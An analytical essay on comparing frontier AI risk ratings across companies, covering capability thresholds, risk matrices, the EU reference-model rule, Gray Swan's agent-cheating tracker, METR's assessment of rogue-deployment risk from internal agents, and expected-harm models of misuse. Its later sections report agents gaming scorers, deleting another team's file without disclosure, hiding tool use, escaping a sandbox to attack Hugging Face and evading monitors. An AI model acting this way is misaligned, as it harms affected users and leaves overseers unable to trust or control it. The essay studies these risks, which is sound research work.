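Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, none called High or Critical. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. At the first weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For more dangerous abilities, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the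 model reliably. Earlier versions listed the controls for each future level, an approach Anthropic came to consider too rigid.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, the one in METR's comparison, defines each as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took measures to prevent it.

### The same word for different abilities

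The table shows how four companies define one of their levels for weapons.

| Company | Level | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic | First weapons threshold | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
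| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft | Critical | Low-skilled actors | Develop and deliver a known threat |

A model that makes it much easier for a beginner to build a known weapon is Critical at Microsoft but may only be High at OpenAI. Google uses the word "critical" for all its levels, but its first level for these weapons is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

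The companies also measure help against different baselines. For its High level in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a company's new releases don't lower the rating of its next model, though they can on the jailbreak severity scale. But a model could add a lot to the tools of 2021 and much less to the best AI models of 2023.

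Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, give numbers for AI research. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. One sign of Anthropic's threshold is that the overall pace of progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. A model that tripled the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without showing this sign of OpenAI's Critical level.

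Anthropic's version is also harder to meet than it sounds, because progress compounds. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI models by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. In July, Anthropic added that a constant overall pace of progress doesn't count, even if the pace would have been much slower without AI.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically for cyberattacks, so its policy has no level to compare with OpenAI's cyber rating. OpenAI also has a second set of risk tiers, in a framework it published in May 2026 for European and Californian rules, but these aren't interchangeable with the levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the second framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, far below the severe harm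 in the *Preparedness Framework*.

The Michael Dukakis Institute, which proposes a public registry of AI capabilities, objects that OpenAI sets the "Critical" threshold, defines the scale and does the assessment. It points out that nobody outside the company can say whether the level corresponds to another developer's. A registry would help if it recorded the test results behind each rating, but collecting the companies' own labels would not make them comparable.

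Even within one company, the levels are ordinal, so they don't measure how much more dangerous a Critical model is than a High one, or how two High models compare. The European code of practice, which METR quotes, requires measurable tiers with at least one that the model has not reached, which leaves room to record further progress. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the top level of its own cyber scale in September 2026, so a much more capable successor would get the same rating.

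### Ratings given as a precaution

OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical before it had established that the model reached that level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Based on this evidence, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

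This caution makes sense, because waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model poorly protected. But the same level can then rest on quite different evidence. On 7 August the level meant that Astra might have the ability, and by 1 September it meant that Astra had shown the ability.

Suppose two companies rate a model High unless they can rule out that it would reach a threshold score of 60 with the best elicitation. The first company tests briefly and estimates that its model would score between 25 and 65. The second tests thoroughly and estimates between 52 and 58. Only the first model is rated High, although the second is probably more capable. More testing could lower the first model's rating without any change to the model.

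A company can also take some of the precautions of a higher risk level without assigning that level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was part of what the higher level required. Someone comparing only the official levels would miss this precaution.

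A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean more risk once safeguards are in place. OpenAI rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so Sol complied 4.8 times as often. If risk is ability multiplied by compliance, Astra would have to be more than 4.8 times as useful to an attacker to be the riskier model. That is possible, since Astra can carry out attacks that Sol can't, but the two ratings aren't enough to determine whether it is true. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

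The ratings also don't show what counts as sufficient protection. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the framework would change. Two weeks later, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the framework. It described them in some detail but gave no refusal rate or attack cost that a Critical model must reach, so outsiders can't apply the same standard to another company's model.

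### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

Both OpenAI and Anthropic make some of their commitments depend on what other developers do. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but it allows weaker safeguards, not a release without any.

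The condition about overall risk matters most. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 95%. If OpenAI only had to be more protective than the rival, it could weaken its safeguards until they stopped 51%. This would add little risk if the rival's model was equally capable and every attacker could already use it. But if 100 attackers can use only OpenAI's model, or need an ability that only it has, the number who get through would rise from 5 to 49.

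OpenAI would also have to show that its safeguards are stronger, which requires a safeguard ranking across companies. FAR.AI's leaderboard clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from Grok 4.5, but not from Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic changed its approach more fundamentally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It reasons that a careful developer that pauses alone may lose its ability to do safety research and let developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The current policy makes specific commitments for three situations.

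| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

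"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. The table leaves out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use a competitor as an excuse, but they also require it to make a comparison that has no agreed method, using whatever its competitors have disclosed.

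Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Version 3.4 leaves Anthropic free to do this at any time, so outsiders can't tell from the pause alone which threshold, if any, a model has crossed.

### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a common way to combine ordinal levels. It is a grid that gives a rating to each combination of probability level and severity level. The European code accepts this format for risk estimates. Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

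Suppose a matrix rates a probability below 10% as low and one from 10% to 50% as medium, and rates damage from $100 million to $1 billion as medium.

| | Probability | Damage | Cell | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | 9% (low) | $900 million (medium) | Low–medium | $81 million |
| Risk 2 | 11% (medium) | $110 million (medium) | Medium–medium | $12.1 million |

Risk 2 is in the higher-rated cell, but Risk 1 is almost seven times as large. Their probabilities are nearly equal but fall on either side of a category boundary. The large difference in damage doesn't affect the rating because both values are in the same category. Narrower categories would make such errors smaller, but different values within a category would still be rated the same.

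Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when its two measures are negatively correlated, as capability and compliance may well be. Suppose a matrix rates a model as low risk if its capability and compliance are both below 50%, and as medium risk if exactly one of them is above. Take a group of models whose two figures always add up to 75%.

| Capability | Compliance | Rating | Product |
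|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | Medium | 3.5% |
| 60% | 15% | Medium | 9% |
| 45% | 30% | Low | 13.5% |
| 40% | 35% | Low | 14% |

In this group, every model rated low has a larger product than every model rated medium. An evaluator who used the matrix to pick the riskier of two models with different ratings would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

A matrix is still useful for deciding who should look at a risk, or for showing that a risk is far from every boundary, but it is poor for ranking models with similar levels. The evaluator who filled in the cells usually had estimates of probability and damage, and comparing those directly avoids the error.

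### The European reference-model rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a way to compare models without combining levels. A provider that has signed the code can do less testing for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For instance, it doesn't need an independent external evaluation of that risk.

The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has, and must have no other good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. In practice, this favours comparisons between a company's own models, which it can test with the same tools and effort.

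The new model then has to meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen. The model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also know of no difference in abilities, propensities, safeguards or conditions of use that could be expected to increase the risk.

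The benchmark condition is a dominance test, so the result doesn't depend on weights or scales. The table applies it to two invented models.

| Cyber benchmark | Reference | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| Hacking puzzles | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Simulated network attacks | 30 | 25 | 33 |
| Average | 43 | 41 | 29 |

Model M passes because it scores no higher than the reference model on any benchmark. Model N fails because it scores higher on network attacks alone, although its average is 14 points below the reference model's and M's is only 2 points below. N's failure means that it could be more useful for one kind of attack and that the provider has to run the full set of tests to find out, but it doesn't show that N is riskier.

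The code allows providers to ignore minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The provider of N might argue that three points on network attacks is such an increase. Dominance can't support that argument, because the provider would need to know how points on the benchmark relate to harm.

The rule needs some tolerance because test scores are noisy. If a new model were exactly as capable as the reference, it would have an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With five independent benchmarks and no tolerance, it would pass all five only about 3% of the time. Suppose the rule treats a score increase as "negligible" if it is within two standard errors, or about 14 points for tests of 100 tasks with scores near 50%. An equally capable model would then pass 89% of the time, but so would 60% of models that are truly five points better on every test. With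 1,000 tasks per test, two standard errors is less than five points, and only about 1% of those better models would pass.

Saturated tests cause a different problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no successor could score higher, and even a more capable one would pass that part of a comparison with Astra. OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws because it suspected that Astra might have seen the older ones in training.

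The third condition covers what benchmarks miss. A model with M's scores would fail it if the provider released the weights and the reference model was closed. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two versions of one model, are a harder case. If Fable 5 is the reference, Mythos 5's weaker safeguards count against it, and the rule doesn't let Mythos 5's narrower access make up for them. This strictness is reasonable because a model that fails only has to undergo more testing.

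### Relative capability assessments

Developers use a similar method in their own policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative capability assessments, which compare a new model with one that the developer has already evaluated. These assessments can support a release if the new model is less capable than a model that was safe enough without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that was safe with particular safeguards and the developer applies similar ones to it.

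The second way holds safeguards roughly constant and compares only capability, so the developer doesn't have to convert between the two. It doesn't work if the new model is both more capable and better protected, as Astra was relative to Sol. The developer then has to judge whether the safeguards have improved enough to offset the added capability.

The forum is more flexible than the European rule about models that do better than the reference. If a model is far from any worrying threshold, a modest increase may not require closer testing, since even a large measurement error wouldn't bring it near. Near a threshold, a small increase may matter a lot. This is sensible, but a developer can't tell how far a model is from a threshold just by ranking scores. If the threshold is the ability to help a novice build a weapon, the developer must have some idea of which benchmark score corresponds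 to it.

When a relative assessment is inconclusive, developers can test whether the model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. They can also simulate a large part of an attack and compare how people do with and without the model. These tests cost more than benchmarks but come closer to measuring uplift.

The forum lists several ways the comparison can go wrong. A low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, as it did when the released gpt-oss scored 0 on a biology test. A model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while scoring lower on older tests. Developers also run and score the same benchmark differently, so a comparison that works between two OpenAI models may fail between an OpenAI model and a Google model.

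### Grades for companies

Scorecards avoid many of these measurement problems by grading the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives companies letter grades for their safety practices and converts them to numbers in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. On the usual American scale, an A counts 4, a B 3 and a C 2, so a company with one A and one C ties with a company that has two Bs. If an A counted 5, the first company would be ahead, and the letters alone don't determine which scale is right.

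In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could use them to find practices to copy from one another, but each score is a weighted sum, so different weights could change the ranking of companies with different strengths.

Neither scorecard ranks models by risk. The world's most capable model may come from a company with excellent policies, while a company with no policy may build one that can't help anyone with a serious attack. A company's policies affect risk by changing how it tests and protects its models, but the grade doesn't measure the resulting risk.

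METR's comparison of company safety policies lists nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and records which companies include them, without scoring the policies. Anthropic's and Meta's policies both had all nine, but Anthropic scored more than twice as high as Meta on EuroSafeAI's index. Companies whose policies include the same elements can therefore have models that respond very differently to harmful requests. Meta's low score doesn't show that it broke its commitments, because the score partly reflects a small Llama model that is older than the policy and probably too weak to reach any of its thresholds.

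## Comparing models by their own misconduct: Gray Swan's tracker and METR's risk report

Most of the comparisons so far concern people who want a model's help to do harm. An AI agent can also do harm nobody asked for, such as deleting someone's files to finish a job sooner. This kind of risk depends on how often the agent misbehaves (its propensity), what it can do, and whether anyone would notice and stop it. Refusal rates matter little for it.

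The security startup Gray Swan measures how prone AI models are to misconduct. Its tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, instead gives a written judgement on the agents that four AI companies use internally.

### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

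Gray Swan calculates the rate at which a model cheats in each of the 25 scenarios, then averages those rates. The table gives the average rates for eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

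The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, but a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its rate. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Opus 5 cheated more often than Neon.

A cheating rate has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as Astra. It is less certain that the difference is real. The interval for Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable 5.2, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about what 140 independent runs would give. If the other rates are equally precise, Astra clearly cheats less than Neon, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheat more than the other six models in the table. Opus 5.5's true rate could be as low as Astra's or as high as Neon's.

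The rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between scenarios. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can look up the ones closest to its own work.

### How instructions and teammates change the rate

In November 2026, Hoang repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what the player can work out by its own thinking. Astra did not use the engine in any of the next five games, and lost all five.

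Astra's cheating rate was therefore 100% or 0%, depending on one definition in the prompt. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That seems fair, although Astra did not mention the engine, which makes the innocent explanation less convincing.

Clearer instructions don't always help this much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after an anti-cheating prompt. A ranking by cheating rate can therefore depend on the evaluator's prompt.

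The same study shows that a model's propensity to cheat can distort its capability score. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. An evaluator who doesn't check for cheating may rank a model as highly capable because it is good at finding the answers rather than solving the tasks.

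Agents also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A rate measured on single agents may therefore not hold when a company runs them in large teams.

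### Cheating that nobody detects

Evaluators can only count the cheating they detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. AISI uses an AI monitor to search models' reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST likewise presents its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

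A ranking can be reversed if the monitor misses a larger share of one model's cheating than another's. Suppose the first model has a measured rate of 4% and the monitor misses 80% of its cheating, while the second has a measured rate of 10% and the monitor misses 20%. The true rates are 20% and 12.5%, so the first model cheats more often despite its lower measured rate.

Training can produce this kind of difference. Hu, Ward and colleagues explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. A low rate of detected misconduct is reassuring only if the evaluator can detect what the model has learned to do.

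*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on unreliable judges by planting known shortcuts in computer tasks, so software can detect when a model takes one. The count is more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a model may still find others.

### Why the order is not a risk order

A model's total harm also depends on how much people use it, how much of its cheating is stopped, and how much damage the rest does. The table shows two hypothetical models over one month.

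| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Cheating rate | 1% | 50% |
| Runs with cheating | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Share caught before any damage | 60% | 90% |
| Runs that do damage | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Average damage | $20 | $5 |
| Total damage | $800,000 | $25,000 |

W cheats 50 times as often per run as V, but V has 100 times as many runs, so it produces twice as many incidents. V is also more capable, so its cheating is harder to catch and does more damage each time. In total, V's cheating does 32 times as much damage as W's.

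A company choosing between them for a fixed amount of work should still prefer V. V causes 8 cents of damage per run and W causes 25 cents, so if W took over V's ten million runs, the total damage would rise to $2.5 million. The cheating rate therefore ranks these two models correctly for the buyer, but not for a regulator who wants to know which model is doing more harm now.

Runs also vary in length. If an agent has a 1% chance of cheating in each hour of work, it will cheat at least once in 18% of twenty-hour runs. Customers tend to give stronger models longer jobs, so a rate measured on short tasks may understate how often a strong model's runs include misconduct.

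Misconduct varies even more in severity than in volume. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the scorer. A count of cheating runs gives each of those runs the same weight as one in which an agent deletes another team's file.

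*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives a rough idea of how much the harm varies between incidents. The site collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and had an AI classifier rate the harm: 40.7% negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. If a minor incident costs $100, a significant one $10,000 and a severe one $1 million, severe incidents account for about 95% of the total cost. The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to post about serious incidents. But if real costs are anywhere near this uneven, the rate of severe incidents matters far more than the overall rate, and 25 scenarios with a few runs each are too few to measure it.

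The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and more harmful when they work.

The best argument for taking the order seriously is that cheating is a sign of larger problems. Cawley (2026) quotes this view in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some experimental evidence supports it. Faisal reports an August finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat in training later developed more serious misalignment. A rate of 50% is therefore a reason to investigate a model, even if the cheating in the test would have done almost no harm. It is much less clear that the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% predicts anything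 about severe misconduct.

Gray Swan doesn't combine its benchmarks into an overall score. Astra does better than Neon on cheating and on chemical and biological misuse. Its biological safeguards fail in 2.9% of single attempts, compared with 6.2% for Neon's. But according to Faisal, Neon does better than Astra against attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, and Google's newest Gemini models are among the most resistant to these attacks.

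### METR's judgement on internal agents

AI companies use their strongest models internally as agents that write code and run experiments, sometimes before anyone else can use them. METR, the independent evaluator that produced the comparison of company policies, assessed these agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

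METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they use agents as evidence on agents' means. If progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

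In assessing agents' motives, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to propensity benchmarks, which are the kind of test Gray Swan runs. It relied more on real incidents, training incentives and the companies' own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

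METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each case by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. In 25 incidents the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase the logs. These grades capture some of the severity that a cheating rate leaves out. But METR did not include every cheating attempt it found, so readers can't use the list to calculate a rate or compare models.

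To assess opportunity, METR looked at whether the companies would catch an attempt. The agents still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which makes them easier to monitor. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and sometimes failed.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

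This method avoids converting between scales. A rogue deployment needs all three ingredients, so METR only has to judge whether the agents have enough of each for a given outcome. It doesn't have to decide how much extra deceptiveness offsets better monitoring. However, two companies can get the same verdict when one barely meets the threshold for a small deployment and the other nearly meets the threshold for a robust one.

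### No ranking of companies

METR gave one verdict for the four companies together and tried not to invite comparisons between them on capability or safety. It assessed companies rather than individual models, so the report doesn't rank models either.

The terms of access made a ranking difficult. Any company could leave the pilot without the public knowing, any time before it approved the release of its private information. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned the removals only when it considered the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. If METR had planned to publish a ranking, the company that expected to come last would have had the strongest reason to leave. The developer of Grok 4.7, which has the second-highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, isn't among the four companies, and outsiders can't tell whether it ever took part.

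METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls. A reader commenting on the summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it sells private evaluations to developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

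### A rate or a judgement

Gray Swan can run the same test on every new model, and anyone can compare the results. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, because Gray Swan keeps the items private. But a difference in misconduct rate between two models is fairly easy to interpret, as long as the scenarios stay the same.

METR's verdict is harder to repeat. It covers a single month, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. METR tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. If the second verdict is worse, readers will need to know how much of the change comes from the agents and how much from differences in access or in the judgement of METR's staff.

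For the risk from internal agents, though, METR's evidence is much more relevant. Suppose two companies use the same agent with the same cheating rate. One lets it change the code that trains the next model and checks a tenth of its work, while the other confines it to a test server and checks everything. The first company runs a much greater risk, and no public benchmark can show the difference. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends that outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

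Such reports could bring the two approaches closer together if they gave the number of agent runs at each company and the number of incidents at each level of severity. The counts could still mislead, because a company with better monitors can report more incidents. Suppose agents at one company cause 1,000 incidents and its monitors catch 900, while agents at another cause 2,000 and its monitors catch 600. The first company would report more incidents, even though it had half as many and missed only 100, compared with 1,400 at the second. An evaluator working inside both companies could test the monitors and estimate how many incidents each company misses.

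## Converting everything into expected harm

The comparison of models V and W gave a result in dollars of damage, and an evaluator can measure misuse the same way. Once every measure is a probability or an amount of damage, the evaluator can multiply them to get expected harm, without choosing weights. Expected harm is the common unit that Welsch's clean solution requires.

### The chain

For misuse, the calculation has four factors:

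extra harm per year = would-be attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × damage per success

The number of attackers depends on the deployment context. The second factor is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards before giving up or losing the account. It depends on how much time and money a jailbreak takes and how much the attacker is willing to put in. For an open-weight model, this chance is close to 100%. Uplift is how many percentage points the model adds to an attacker's chance of success. The formula uses this increase because attackers stopped by the safeguards still have whatever chance they had without the model.

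Take a new pair of models. A is capable and well protected, while B is weak and poorly protected.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get past the safeguards | 2% | 60% |
| Uplift, best guess | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| Extra successful attacks | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Uplift, plausible range | 1 to 10 points | 0.1 to 0.4 points |
| Extra successful attacks, range | 0.2 to 2.0 | 0.6 to 2.4 |

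B is slightly riskier on the best guesses, but the ranges overlap too much to determine the order. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two models' values are independent, the ranges still give B about a 70% chance of being the riskier model.

Measuring A's uplift would narrow the comparison most, because its range spans a factor of ten and B's only a factor of four. If A's uplift were below 3 points, B would be riskier whatever its own uplift was. The 2% also needs checking, because A's total would double if the true figure were 4%, whereas B's 60% can't rise by more than two thirds.

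Ranking two models by expected harm takes fewer estimates than calculating the harm from each. If both models face the same attackers and each successful attack does the same damage, the number of attackers and the damage per attack don't affect the ranking. B lets through 30 times as many attackers as A, so A is riskier only if its uplift is more than 30 times B's. The best guess for that ratio is 25, which would make B riskier, but it could be anywhere from 2.5 to 100, so the order is uncertain. This method fails if the more capable model attracts more attackers or makes bigger attacks possible, and either seems likely when the gap in ability is large.

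### From red-team hours to attacks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The goal is to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less expected harm than a set threshold.

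The evidence starts with a red team, paid testers who try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests. Each tester produces a curve of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards. A separate test estimates the delay an account ban causes, and the developer adds this delay to the curves.

An uplift model then turns time into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage per success (D), how long novices are willing to keep trying, and their chance of success without the assistant. Capability tests help estimate their chance with an unprotected version. The expected harm is

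R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers persist. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. If evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The assistant's contribution is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

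Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 10% chance of success once the assistant has answered 90 requests. Without safeguards, at three requests a day, this takes 30 days. If 40% of attackers last that long, the expected number of successes is four a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of attackers last the full 90, that number falls to 0.5. If reaching the same point without an assistant takes a year and 1% of attackers persist, the baseline is 0.1. The assistant therefore adds 3.9 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.4 with them.

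The answer depends heavily on how long attackers would keep trying, which no red team can measure. If 20% of attackers rather than 5% would last 90 days, the safeguarded assistant adds 1.9 successes, almost five times as many.

The model also accounts for how quickly a developer fixes problems, which FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need months to finish an attempt, so a developer who responds within one month stays below it. The argument fails for harms that attackers can cause in a few days or with a handful of requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

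The model rests on six assumptions, and the paper concedes that some are false. One is that the number of attempts per year stays fixed, and another is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. As a remedy, the paper proposes choosing cautious values wherever there is doubt.

Cautious estimates work when the claim is that risk lies below a threshold, because if an overestimate is below the threshold, the true risk is too. They don't work for ranking, because if caution inflates one model's estimate tenfold and another's twofold, that difference may determine the order. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they don't apply it to any real product.

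### From benchmark scores to ransom payments

SaferAI starts its estimates of harm from existing crime. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

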